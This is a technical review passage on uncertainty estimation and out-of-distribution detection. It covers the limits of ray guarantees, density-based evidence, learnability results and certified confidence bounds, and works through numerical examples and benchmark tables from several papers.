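The natural posterior network's average confidence, relative to its confidence on clean images, fell fastest of the models compared as CIFAR-10 photographs were more severely corrupted. But the size of a relative decline depends on the scale used to measure confidence. If evidence falls from 100 to 50, it drops by half, while its square falls from 10,000 to 2,500 and drops by three quarters, even though both measures rank the inputs identically. A steeper relative decline is therefore weak evidence that one model detects corruption better than another.

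### Noise states in reinforcement learning

Charpentier and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents with each of the four uncertainty methods on three simulated tasks, using five random seeds each. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, in Acrobot it swings up a two-part arm, and in LunarLander it lands a spacecraft. The agents learned to predict the long-run value of each action. The researchers saved 20 versions of each agent during training, then compared epistemic uncertainty over ten ordinary episodes with that over ten episodes in which every state was random noise.

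The deep kernel model and the posterior network reached AUC-ROC scores that the paper calls "very high", while dropout and the ensemble did poorly. The scores are plotted but not listed.

In all three tasks, each number in an OOD state is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the noise isn't extreme. A CartPole noise state has four numbers, so its typical distance from the origin is about 1.9, and only about one in 20,000 is more than 5 away. The typical distance is 2.4 for Acrobot, whose states have six numbers, and 2.7 for LunarLander, whose states have eight.

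Real states can be much farther from the origin than the typical noise state. An Acrobot state contains the sine and cosine of two joint angles, plus two angular velocities. If the velocities are 2 and 3 radians per second, the state is √(2 + 4 + 9), or about 3.9, from the origin.

The noise is easy to recognise for other reasons. A CartPole episode ends when the pole tilts more than 15 degrees, or 0.26 radians. About 79% of the noise states have a larger tilt than that, so a rule that checked only the angle would have an AUC-ROC of about 0.90. In Acrobot, the squares of each angle's sine and cosine add up to 1, which is almost never true of noise. In LunarLander, two of the eight numbers in a real state are always 0 or 1 because they record whether each leg is touching the ground.

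The ensemble's members predict values on an unbounded scale, so its variance would go to infinity on extreme states, as it does in other regression problems. The ensemble should have detected the noise states if they had been far enough out, so its poor scores also suggest that they were not. The experiment therefore shows that the deep kernel model and the posterior network respond better than the ensemble to unfamiliar states at moderate distances. This is arguably more valuable than good behavior in the limit, but the theorems don't predict it.

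Charpentier and colleagues found that batch normalisation after the encoder appeared to improve both models. They attribute this to a better match between the features and the inducing points or the density. The ray guarantee is the same with or without this layer at test time, so it can't explain the improvement.

A second experiment matches the theorem more closely. It perturbs a state s by replacing it with (1 + x)s, where x is normally distributed with mean 0. This moves the state along the line through s and the origin, as in the theorem. The deep kernel model and the posterior network consistently became more uncertain as the perturbations grew stronger.

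The factors were modest, however. Their videos of the posterior network show perturbation strengths of 0.5 and 2. If strength means the standard deviation of x, then at strength 2 about a third of the perturbed states end up closer to the origin than they started, and only 2% end up more than five times as far from it. The experiment shows that uncertainty rises along rays near the data, but not that it approaches the prior. They also perturbed the agent's actions and the physics of each task. Perturbed actions were the hardest to detect, and the paper acknowledges that none of the four methods has a guarantee for them.

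### Earlier scores for SNGP and DUE

The experiments that made SNGP and DUE well known also used valid photographs. Pretraining the encoder on ImageNet improved DUE's detection scores but did not change its ray guarantee, so the gain came entirely from better features.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. For SNGP on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Charpentier and colleagues measured an AUC-PR of 0.80, while Liu and colleagues had reported 0.990 in 2020. Liu and colleagues used a large Wide ResNet, whereas Charpentier and colleagues used a small convolutional network that classified only 84% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The gap can widen further depending on which inputs count as the positive class.

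### Comparing reported uncertainty with the truth

All these tests use detection as a substitute for measuring epistemic uncertainty, because nobody knows the correct value for a photograph. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) constructs problems in which the correct value can be calculated.

The researchers kept the inputs of 13 real datasets, such as measurements of concrete and wine, and replaced the outcomes with artificial ones. For each task, they drew a function at random from a known distribution, evaluated it at the inputs and added noise of known size. Given a training sample, they could compute which functions remained plausible and how much those functions differed at any input. Combining the 13 datasets with three families of functions, four types of noise and two ways of choosing the training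 sample gave 312 tasks, each repeated ten times.

Their main measure of the true epistemic uncertainty at x is

Var[f(x)] + (E[f(x)] − prediction)²,

where the mean and variance are over the functions that remain plausible. Suppose these functions have a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25 at some input, and the model predicts 3. The uncertainty is then 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The second term penalises a model that is confidently wrong because it trained badly or has the wrong form. For every method, the reported uncertainty followed the first term more closely than the sum.

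Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods and measured the rank correlation between each method's reported epistemic uncertainty and the true value. A Gaussian process applied directly to the inputs, with a second Gaussian process for the noise, had the highest correlation, 0.69. A regression version of SNGP reached 0.65 and deep kernel learning 0.38. The evidential regression network was one of the two worst.

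The deep kernel model in this comparison has the form the theorem requires, since it applies a Matérn kernel to between two and eight features from a ReLU encoder, and its finite set of training points serve as the inducing points. SNGP used between 512 and 2,048 random cosines, for which the limit fails. So the model with the guarantee ranked inputs much less accurately than the model without it. This does not contradict the theorem, because the tasks use realistic inputs, but it is hard to argue that the guarantee is a good guide to the quality of the uncertainty.

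The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the two models differ in their encoders, how they approximate the Gaussian process, and whether the noise can vary with the input. Wizgall and colleagues suspected feature collapse and tested spectral normalisation on eight other neural methods, though not on deep kernel learning. For the four methods that compute uncertainty from a single network's features, spectral normalisation raised the correlation with the true value by 0.10 to 0.11. They also tested strong weight decay, to check whether any regularisation would have the same effect, and it achieved at most half that gain. Ensembles and dropout, which rely on disagreement between predictions, did not improve.

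Spectral normalisation did better here than in most of the image experiments. One likely reason is that distances between rows of standardised measurements are more meaningful than distances between pixels. Another is that these encoders didn't have to compress thousands of values into a few hundred features.

### Red wine and white wine

Wizgall and colleagues also ran a detection test that controlled for distance. They trained models on white wines, described by eleven chemical measurements, and tested whether epistemic uncertainty separated red wines from held-out white wines. They then repeated the test on a subset of about 134 wines of each colour, chosen so that the reds and whites were equally far from the training data in Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the measurements vary and correlate.

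| Method | AUC-ROC, all wines | AUC-ROC, equal distances |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process on the inputs | 0.979 | 0.566 |
| Bayesian linear regression | 0.979 | 0.485 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Deep kernel learning | 0.867 | 0.469 |
| Evidential regression | 0.482 | 0.569 |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 0.997 | 0.954 |

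With all wines included, the task is easy, and distance from the training data is enough to detect the red wines. Even Bayesian linear regression, whose variance never returns to a prior level, nearly matches the best score. Deep kernel learning does worse than these methods despite its guarantee. The guarantee holds in the limit of increasing distance from the training data, and the red wines are evidently too close for it to help.

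At equal distances, the ranking changes completely. The ensemble does best, SNGP scores slightly above guessing, and deep kernel learning scores slightly below it. The classifier's score of 0.954 shows that the two colours remain chemically distinct. For example, the matched red wines contain much less sulphur dioxide and are higher in pH and in two measures of acidity.

A low detection score here doesn't necessarily mean that a model's uncertainty is wrong. For the tasks whose outcomes came from a Gaussian process, Wizgall and colleagues computed the true posterior variance and used it as a detector. It scored 0.986 on all wines but only 0.643 at equal distances. An ideal model would therefore miss many red wines, because knowing about white wine helps predict the artificial outcome for a similar red one. The ensemble scored 0.645 on the same tasks.

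SNGP's uncertainty estimates were nonetheless wrong for the red wines. At equal distances, the true variance was typically 1.36 times as high for red wines as for white. The ensemble's ratio was 1.49, while SNGP's was 0.85, so SNGP gave slightly lower uncertainty for the unfamiliar red wines than for the white. Overall, SNGP's estimates still followed the true variance more closely than the ensemble's, even after adjustment for distance, with a correlation of 0.76 against 0.37.

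This result comes from one pair of datasets with a small matched sample, and Wizgall and colleagues describe it as an illustration. To quantify how much the choice of test matters, they compared the detection ranking of the methods with their ranking by true epistemic uncertainty, using a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and 0.5 for unrelated ones. Agreement was 0.89 when the test included all wines and 0.64 when it included only those at equal distances.

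## Inputs that are out of distribution but not far in feature space

At equal distances from the training data, most of the models in the wine experiment barely distinguished red wine from white, although a classifier trained on both colours could tell them apart. More generally, even if an encoder met every condition of the ray theorems and a density model matched the distribution of the training features exactly, an input from another source could still have features that are common in the training data. The model would then assign it a lot of evidence.

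### Features that serve the task

Charpentier and colleagues list this as a limitation of the natural posterior network. If the task is to classify shapes, the encoder may keep no information about colour, and the network will then probably miss a change in colour. This feature collapse comes from learning the task well.

They chose task-specific features because density models fitted to raw pixels are poor at detecting unfamiliar images. They argue that a density should work better on a few features that carry meaning for the task. However, the model then needs labelled examples and can recognise an input as OOD only with respect to its task. They consider this task-dependent definition of OOD reasonable in practice.

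Low uncertainty is often appropriate when only the colour changes. A purple triangle is still a triangle, so the prediction is right and flagging it would only send a correct answer for review. But if every training shape was black, the encoder ignores colour because the training task didn't require it, and the training data can't show that colour is irrelevant.

The definition works less well for objects that belong to none of the training classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on only the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 and then showed it dogs. The network didn't need to learn what separates cats from dogs for this task, and the features of the two overlapped heavily. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class had an AUC-ROC of 0.537, barely above guessing. Many of these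 dogs are in distribution by the task-dependent definition, even though every class the network can assign to them is wrong.

A better score computed from the same features would not help much. Suppose the feature distributions of ordinary and OOD inputs share 80% of their probability mass. At any cutoff, the detector's flag rate for OOD inputs can then be at most 20 percentage points higher than its flag rate for ordinary inputs, which limits its AUC-ROC to 0.68. This limit holds for any function of the features, including a Gaussian process or the exact feature density.

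Li and colleagues estimated this limit for real networks by fitting a linear classifier to the features of four models trained on ImageNet, using examples of both ordinary and OOD images. Even though it had seen OOD examples in training, the classifier could not cleanly separate the harder OOD datasets from the ordinary images. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear classifier might do better on the same features.

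They also found the opposite problem, where the features contain the relevant difference but irrelevant differences obscure it. When they kept only the combinations of features that best exposed a particular OOD dataset, the AUC-ROC of the Mahalanobis detector rose by more than 10 points on average. But those combinations made the detector worse on other datasets, so choosing them requires knowing something about the OOD inputs.

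### Densities depend on the coordinates

Density-based evidence would have a problem even if the encoder lost no information. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) starts from the determinant correction that normalizing flows use. An invertible map g divides the density at each point x by |det ∂g/∂x|, so the density falls where g spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together.

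An invertible map can change which of two inputs has the higher density, even though it discards no information. If unusualness is judged by density, the map can therefore change which inputs count as unusual.

For example, suppose a factory makes cubes with side length x between 0 and 1 cm, and the density of x is 2x, so small cubes are rare. We could describe each cube equally well by its face area, x², or its volume, x³. The table compares a small cube with a large one, using a total evidence budget of 100.

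| Description of the cube | Density, side 0.1 | Density, side 0.9 | Evidence, side 0.1 | Evidence, side 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side x | 0.20 | 1.80 | 20 | 180 |
| Face area x² | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Volume x³ | 6.67 | 0.74 | 667 | 74 |

All three densities are exactly right. The small cube has the lower density if the model measures sides, the large cube has the lower density if it measures volumes, and the two have equal density if it measures areas. The probability that a cube has a side below 0.1 is 1% in every row, because changing coordinates changes densities but not the probabilities of sets.

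Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. For any strictly positive density on a convex region and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible map after which the density at every point equals the score. The map needs to stretch only one coordinate, by the ratio of the old density to the desired score. A suitable choice of coordinates can therefore produce any ranking of the inputs.

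Requiring the features to follow a fixed distribution, such as a standard normal, does not prevent unusual inputs from being mapped to where ordinary ones would be. In two or more dimensions, an invertible map can swap an ordinary point with an unusual one and leave the distribution unchanged. The construction first maps the data to a uniform distribution. It then rotates the points inside a small disc centred midway between the two. The rotation is half a turn at their distance from the centre, which swaps them, and decreases to zero at the disc's edge. This preserves areas, so the distribution stays uniform, and inverting the first map then restores the original distribution.

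In a posterior network, the encoder determines the coordinates, and the ray theorem restricts them only at infinity. A ReLU encoder can approximate x³ arbitrarily closely between 0 and 1 and be linear outside that interval, so the network can satisfy the theorem and still rank the small cube as more familiar.

The prediction layer restricts the encoder further, because the features have to support a linear prediction. But with ten classes, the class probabilities depend on at most nine directions in feature space. An encoder with 32 features has at least 23 other directions, and stretching the features along them changes the evidence but not the prediction. Le Lan and Dinh argue more generally that the problem persists even when the features are low-dimensional and contain only what the task requires.

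### The hidden assumption in a density score

Le Lan and Dinh would accept that some coordinates are better than others and that a good encoder finds them, but they want this assumption stated. One way to state it is to divide the density of the training data by a background density that describes what unfamiliar inputs might look like. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same determinant, which cancels, so the ratio is the same in all coordinates.

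If strange cubes are equally likely to have any side length from 0 to 1, the background density of x is 1, and the ratio is 0.2 for the small cube and 1.8 for the large one. If we use volume instead of side length, the background density at the small cube is 33.3, and the ratio is still 6.67/33.3 = 0.2.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that ranking inputs by their density under the training distribution is optimal if OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the region where training data can occur. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible ranking uses the ratio of the training density to the OOD density, and the OOD density is constant in this case. The assumption depends on how inputs are measured. For example, scoring cubes by the density of their side lengths is optimal if OOD cubes are uniform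 in side length, but if they are uniform in volume, the optimal score is the density of their volumes.

This result supports density-based evidence when the OOD data is uniformly distributed in feature space, but an encoder has no particular reason to make it so. The data also can't be uniform over an entire infinite feature space, because no uniform probability distribution exists there. Järve and colleagues suspect that some change of coordinates always makes the OOD data uniform, but leave this for future work. Even if they are right, finding that change would require knowing the OOD source.

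### Density models that prefer unfamiliar images

The best-known failure of density-based detection comes from experiments in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018). They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on the pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs and measured the likelihood of new images in bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464, while SVHN images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Over 3,072 pixel values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model typically assigned an SVHN image a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a CIFAR-10 test image.

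A flow trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing, and two other types of generative model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, behaved the same way. The effect runs in only one direction, as a flow trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN.

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect partly to the variance of the data. Suppose the training data followed a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions and a second source had the same mean but half the standard deviation. Training points would lie about 55 from the centre and points from the second source about 28. A model that matched the training distribution exactly would give the second source an average log-density 1,152 nats higher than the training data, even though almost no training point lies that close to the centre.

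Posterior networks use far fewer dimensions, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. If 16 features follow a standard normal distribution, an input whose features are exactly at the centre gets about 3,000 times the evidence of a typical training input.

One remedy is to flag inputs whose likelihood is either too high or too low. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed such a test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). It succeeded in many of the difficult cases, but its results on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

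Newer models have not fixed the likelihood itself. The table gives AUC-ROC for detectors whose ordinary images come from CIFAR-10.

| Score | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of pixels, residual flow | 0.026 | 0.635 |
| Likelihood of pixels, continuous flow | 0.105 | 0.496 |
| Typicality, continuous flow | 0.790 | 0.421 |
| Noise test, continuous flow | 0.946 | 0.671 |
| Likelihood of a classifier's features | 0.933 | Not tested |
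| Similarity of ImageNet features | 0.995 | 0.989 |

The three results for continuous flows come from *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026). Its noise test uses the flow to turn an image back into noise. If the model is accurate, the 3,072 numbers it produces from an ordinary image should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the test checks the shape of their distribution and the correlations among them. On SVHN, the test works much better than the likelihood, but faces remain hard to detect.

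The theory behind the test concerns whole distributions, so an OOD source could still produce individual images that the flow turns into ordinary-looking noise. Bomatter and colleagues also found that the flow turned CIFAR-10 images with large plain backgrounds into unusual noise, and the test wrongly flagged them as OOD.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, explain the reversal with an earlier decomposition by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. If the model fits the training distribution P perfectly, the average log-likelihood of ordinary inputs exceeds that of inputs from an OOD source Q by

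KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term is never negative and favours ordinary inputs. The entropy difference favours whichever source is less spread out. In the normal example, the first term is 0.32 nats per dimension and the entropy difference is −0.69, so the OOD source wins by 0.375 per dimension.

Kim and Yoon therefore add noise to each test image before the flow computes its likelihood, with more noise for images whose features are less similar to those of the training images. The features come from a network pretrained on ImageNet. This raised the AUC-ROC on SVHN from 0.026 to 0.992. However, feature similarity alone reached 0.995, and feeding the flow pure noise of the chosen strength instead of the image reached 0.994. On this benchmark, the detection evidently comes from the pretrained features, and the likelihood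 adds nothing.

Posterior networks try to remedy this by estimating density over features instead of pixels. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that their detection scores "strongly" suggest this avoids the flaws of pixel densities. Järve and colleagues tested the idea separately by fitting a diffusion model, which can estimate densities accurately, to the features of a trained classifier. On CIFAR-10, the reversal disappeared and the scores came close to those of leading detectors.

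The result did not hold on ImageNet-200. On OOD datasets similar to the training data, the likelihood had an average AUC-ROC of 0.52, compared with 0.71 for a simple Gaussian fitted to the same features and 0.84 for the best detector tested. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes. If so, a better density model might close the gap, but the experiment doesn't establish that. The natural posterior network was tested on image classification with only ten classes, so those tests can't rule out the same weakness.

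### Whether detection is learnable at all

Each of these methods works for some OOD sources and fails for others. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that some such limitation is unavoidable. The paper extends their 2022 work, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*

In their setting, an algorithm A sees a sample S of n labelled examples, all from the training distribution, and picks a classifier h from a fixed class. The classifier may assign an input to one of the K known classes or call it OOD. Its risk R(h) is its average loss on a test mixture that contains an unknown share of OOD inputs. Detection is learnable over a given set of possible worlds, each with its own training distribution, OOD source and OOD share, if some algorithm satisfies

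E[R(A(S)) − min R(h)] ≤ ε(n)

in every one of them, with an ε(n) that shrinks to zero as n grows. The minimum is over all classifiers in the class. The algorithm need not be perfect, only nearly as good as the best classifier available.

Their first impossibility theorem covers the set of all possible worlds, where detection is not learnable for any class of classifiers that can both accept and reject inputs. The simplest reason is that OOD inputs can overlap with the training inputs. Suppose there is one known class and the OOD source produces exactly the same inputs as the training source. If 30% of test inputs are OOD, accepting everything is best and has an error of 30%. If 70% are OOD, rejecting everything is best, again with an error of 30%. The training examples are identical in the two worlds, so an algorithm that learns to accept everything has an error of 70% in the second, 40 points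 above the best possible, however many examples it sees.

Fang and colleagues prove a matching result for AUC-ROC, even though AUC-ROC does not depend on the share of OOD inputs. The result applies to any class of scores that can rank some pair of inputs in either order.

A second theorem shows that OOD detection can be unlearnable even when ordinary and OOD inputs never overlap. This happens if the class of classifiers can reject any given input, can accept infinitely many inputs, and has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, and it is generally finite for a neural network of fixed size.

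For example, suppose a detector can accept only one interval of numbers. Half the training data lie between 0 and 1, and the other half between 2 and 3. Half of all test inputs are OOD.

| Accepted interval | Error if OOD inputs lie between 1 and 2 | Error if OOD inputs lie between 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 50% | 0% |
| 0 to 1 | 25% | 25% |

Each interval is best in a different world, and the training data don't indicate which world is real. Whatever interval an algorithm chooses, its error in one of the worlds is at least 25 points above the best possible. A detector that could accept two intervals would solve this case but fail on data split into more pieces.

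Fang and colleagues call the requirement for learning "compatibility", which means that for each training distribution, a single classifier must come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible risk both on ordinary inputs and on inputs from every OOD source under consideration. In the same example, the interval from 0 to 3 meets this requirement if OOD inputs can only lie between 4 and 5, but no single interval does if they may also lie between 1 and 2. When the inputs are bounded and the number of possible training distributions is finite, compatibility is necessary and sufficient for learning, and the excess risk can shrink almost as fast as 1/√n.

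Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that the standard is stricter than it needs to be because it demands one rate ε(n) for all worlds. If the number of examples required may differ from one world to another, several of the negative results become positive. This relaxation helps when learning is slow in some worlds, but not in the interval example, where the excess error never shrinks.

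These worst-case theorems rule out any guarantee of near-optimal detection that makes no assumption about the OOD source. A better loss, density or kernel can't provide one, because the missing information is about inputs that the training set doesn't contain. The theorems don't predict a detector's score on any particular benchmark, and Fang and colleagues expect detection to be learnable when OOD images clearly differ from the training images in both content and style.

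The ray guarantees are consistent with this because they make such an assumption, namely that the unfamiliar input is a very large multiple of some fixed input. If a posterior network assigns every ordinary input at least some fixed positive amount of evidence, it will assign less to δx once δ is large enough. The guarantee doesn't cover an image of a dog given to a network trained only on cats, airplanes and trucks, or a number in the gap between two clusters.

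## Guarantees that hold at a stated distance or over a stated region

Unlike the ray guarantees, the bounds in this section are numerical. Some apply beyond a distance that can be calculated, others throughout a region around a given input, and one family at every input. However, most of these methods need OOD examples during training or prior knowledge about the function the network is learning.

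### Comparing two densities

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combine an ordinary classifier with two Gaussian mixtures over the inputs. The first, p_in, models the training inputs. The second, p_out, models a large collection of unrelated images. If q is the classifier's prediction and there are K classes, the final prediction is

(p_in · q + p_out · uniform) / (p_in + p_out).

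A natural posterior network averages in a similar way, but its density is over features, and it uses a constant in place of p_out. The method with p_out applies its densities to the inputs themselves, so an encoder can't map a distant input close to the data, and the proof needs no condition on the slope matrix V.

Suppose the ratio p_in/p_out is at most b throughout some region. Since q never exceeds 1, no class can have a probability in that region above

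(1 + K·b) / (K·(1 + b)).

With ten classes, this cap is 55% for b = 1, 18% for b = 0.1 and 11% for b = 1/89.

Calculating b for a ball of radius R around a point x₀ takes only the triangle inequality. A point in the ball can be at most R closer than x₀ to each centre μₖ of p_in, and at most R farther than x₀ from each centre ν_l of p_out. Therefore

b = Σₖ αₖ exp(−max(d(x₀, μₖ) − R, 0)² / 2σₖ²) / Σ_l β_l exp(−(d(x₀, ν_l) + R)² / 2θ_l²),

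where αₖ and β_l are the heights of the Gaussians, σₖ and θ_l are their widths, and d is a distance that accounts for how pixel values vary and correlate.

A second theorem gives a distance from the training data beyond which every class probability is at most (1 + ε)/K. It requires every Gaussian in p_out to be wider than every Gaussian in p_in, so that p_out dominates far away in all directions. For example, with one Gaussian of each kind, the same centre, 3,072 dimensions and θ = 2σ, the cap falls from 99% at 75.3σ from the centre to 11% at 75.4σ. A typical training image lies about 55σ away. The drop is abrupt because a density ratio in thousands of dimensions changes by an enormous factor over a short distance. The published theorem understates the required distance because the last step of its proof drops a factor of √2. In this example it gives 53σ, where p_in is still far larger than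 p_out. The ball bound, which the experiments rely on, doesn't have this problem.

Meinke and Hein started from 200 images of uniform noise and found the largest ball around each in which their bound kept confidence at or below 1.1 times the uniform level, or 11% for ten classes. They then searched each ball for the image that made each competing detector most confident. The table gives AUC-ROC for models trained on CIFAR-10, and its last column uses the images they found in this search.

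| Model | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise | Worst case in the balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.958 | 0.873 | 0.968 | 0.000 |
| Loss-trained evidential network | 0.923 | 0.873 | 0.899 | 0.000 |
| Ensemble | 0.903 | 0.882 | 0.966 | 0.000 |
| Classifier trained on OOD images | 0.988 | 0.953 | 0.988 | 0.000 |
| Classifier trained on worst-case OOD images | 0.937 | 0.869 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
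| Two densities | 0.982 | 0.942 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The comparison favours the two-density model because that model's own certificate determined the balls. Even so, four detectors that handled plain noise well failed completely on noise altered by an adversary. The classifier trained on worst-case images almost matched the two-density model, but it has no proof. When Meinke and Hein retrained it with noise images and a differently shaped neighbourhood, its score in the last column fell to 0.359.

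The score of 1.000 also depends on the search having found the worst image in each ball. The bound alone guarantees an AUC-ROC of at least 0.947, which is below 1 because the model also gave less than 11% confidence to 5.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

The OOD images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of web photographs. The distance theorem doesn't need real images, because it holds for any sufficiently wide p_out. Real images matter for ordinary detection, where a classifier trained on the same images without densities scored slightly higher on SVHN and CIFAR-100. The certificate comes from the densities, which reduce accuracy only slightly (94.2%, against 94.4% for the ordinary classifier).

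### Certificates around realistic images

A Gaussian mixture over pixels is too crude to separate a chimpanzee from a dog, so this bound is of little use for photographs that resemble the training data. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) instead bounds the classifier's output when every pixel can change by up to a fixed amount.

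Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in a network, layer by layer. If a unit computes 2u − v, with u between 0.4 and 0.6 and v between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The final limits bound how far any class score can exceed another. With ten classes, if no score can exceed another by more than 0.97, no class can have a probability above 22.7%. This was the certified cap for one CIFAR-100 picture of a chimpanzee, given to a network trained on CIFAR-10.

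These limits are usually too loose to be useful in a network that hasn't been trained for them. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained the network to minimise the confidence cap on OOD images, again from Tiny Images. For CIFAR-10, some of those images show the same kinds of object as the training classes, and forcing a low cap on them also lowered confidence on ordinary images. In the model that produced the chimpanzee result, they applied the worst-case loss only to the 80% of OOD images with the lowest caps.

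The certified regions are small. For CIFAR-10, each pixel value may change by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so every image in the region is within 0.55 of the central one, while a typical image is about 30 from the origin. The per-pixel limits are 0.03 for SVHN and 0.3 for MNIST. Each certificate also covers only the region around one image. Training encourages low caps on new OOD images, but they are not guaranteed.

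Bitterwolf and colleagues describe their method's loss of accuracy as small. In a later paper, *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, the same three authors (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) put the earlier method's CIFAR-10 accuracy at 91% and call it far from the state of the art. The earlier method had to use shallow networks because interval bounds become loose in deep ones.

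Their solution is to certify a separate, simpler network. This discriminator estimates the probability s(x) that an input is in-distribution, and the final prediction is

s(x) · q + (1 − s(x)) · uniform.

If s stays below m throughout a region, no class probability there can exceed 1/K + (1 − 1/K)·m, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and m = 0.01, the limit is 10.9%. The bound doesn't depend on the classifier, which can be any deep network.

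The discriminator is built on the assumption that ordinary and OOD inputs are equally common, which can make s too low on ordinary images. Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant Δ to the discriminator's score, but this weakens the certificate. With Δ = 3, an m of 0.01 becomes 0.17 and the cap rises from 10.9% to 25%.

The design also gives a guarantee along rays. The discriminator's last hidden layer has non-negative outputs if it uses ReLU units, and Meinke and colleagues force all the weights on these outputs to be negative. Far along a ray, each output is either constant or grows linearly. If at least one grows, the score goes to minus infinity, s goes to zero and the prediction becomes uniform. As with deep kernel models, the guarantee requires the features to diverge.

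### Gaussian weights in the last layer

Another approach keeps the trained classifier and adds uncertainty about its weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace the last layer's weight vector in a two-class network with a Gaussian distribution that has mean μ and covariance Σ. For features z, the class score then has mean μ·z and variance zᵀΣz. A standard approximation gives the winning class a probability of

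sigmoid( |μ·z| / √(1 + (π/8)·zᵀΣz) ),

where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

As with a linear kernel, the score's mean and standard deviation grow at the same rate along a ray, so the ratio settles at a constant. In the limit the confidence is at most

sigmoid( ‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8) ),

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. This is an improvement on an ordinary ReLU classifier, whose confidence tends to 100%, but the cap can still be very high. If ‖μ‖ is 1, it is 83% for λ = 1 and 99.99999% for λ = 0.01.

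More training data generally weakens the cap. Kristiadi and colleagues obtain Σ from a Laplace approximation, which adds a constant from the prior to the loss's curvature and inverts the result. The curvature is a sum over training examples, so it tends to grow with the dataset, which shrinks Σ and raises the cap. A wider prior lowers the cap but also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs. They chose the prior's width using ordinary validation data and noise images.

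In experiments, they multiplied noise images by a large factor. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with a factor of 100, average confidence fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, almost the ideal 50%. Their theorem doesn't cover more than two classes, and results with more classes were mixed. At a factor of 2,000, Gaussian weights in the last layer reduced confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% on CIFAR-10 but only from 100% to 99.9% on MNIST.

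They also tested deep kernel learning on noise multiplied by 2,000. Its average confidence on this noise was 59% after training on MNIST and 57% after training on CIFAR-10, where uniform predictions would give 10%. This is consistent with the ray guarantee, because returning to the prior variance doesn't by itself make class probabilities uniform. The noise was still easy to detect, with AUC-ROC values of 0.997 and 0.985, because confidence on ordinary images was above 97%.

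### Adding variance that grows faster

Confidence falls to the uniform level only if the standard deviation of the score grows faster than its mean. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) achieves this by adding an independent Gaussian process to each class score.

The process represents infinitely many ReLU units spread evenly along each input axis, all with independent random weights. A unit that switches on at c contributes variance proportional to (x − c)² once x passes c. Integrating this over c from 0 to x gives x³/3. In a finite network, the variance grows only quadratically once x passes the point where the last unit switches on.

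With this cubic term, the ratio inside the sigmoid shrinks like 1/√δ. The following example takes a score with mean 2δ and compares a variance of δ² with a variance of δ² + 0.01δ³.

| δ | Confidence without the added term | Confidence with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 10 | 96% | 95% |
| 100 | 96% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 58% |

The theorem covers any number of classes, and every direction, because the added process acts directly on the input. Kristiadi and colleagues prove it with the approximation above, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that approximation. Once the added noise dominates, all K scores are nearly independent draws from the same distribution, so each class is equally likely to have the highest score.

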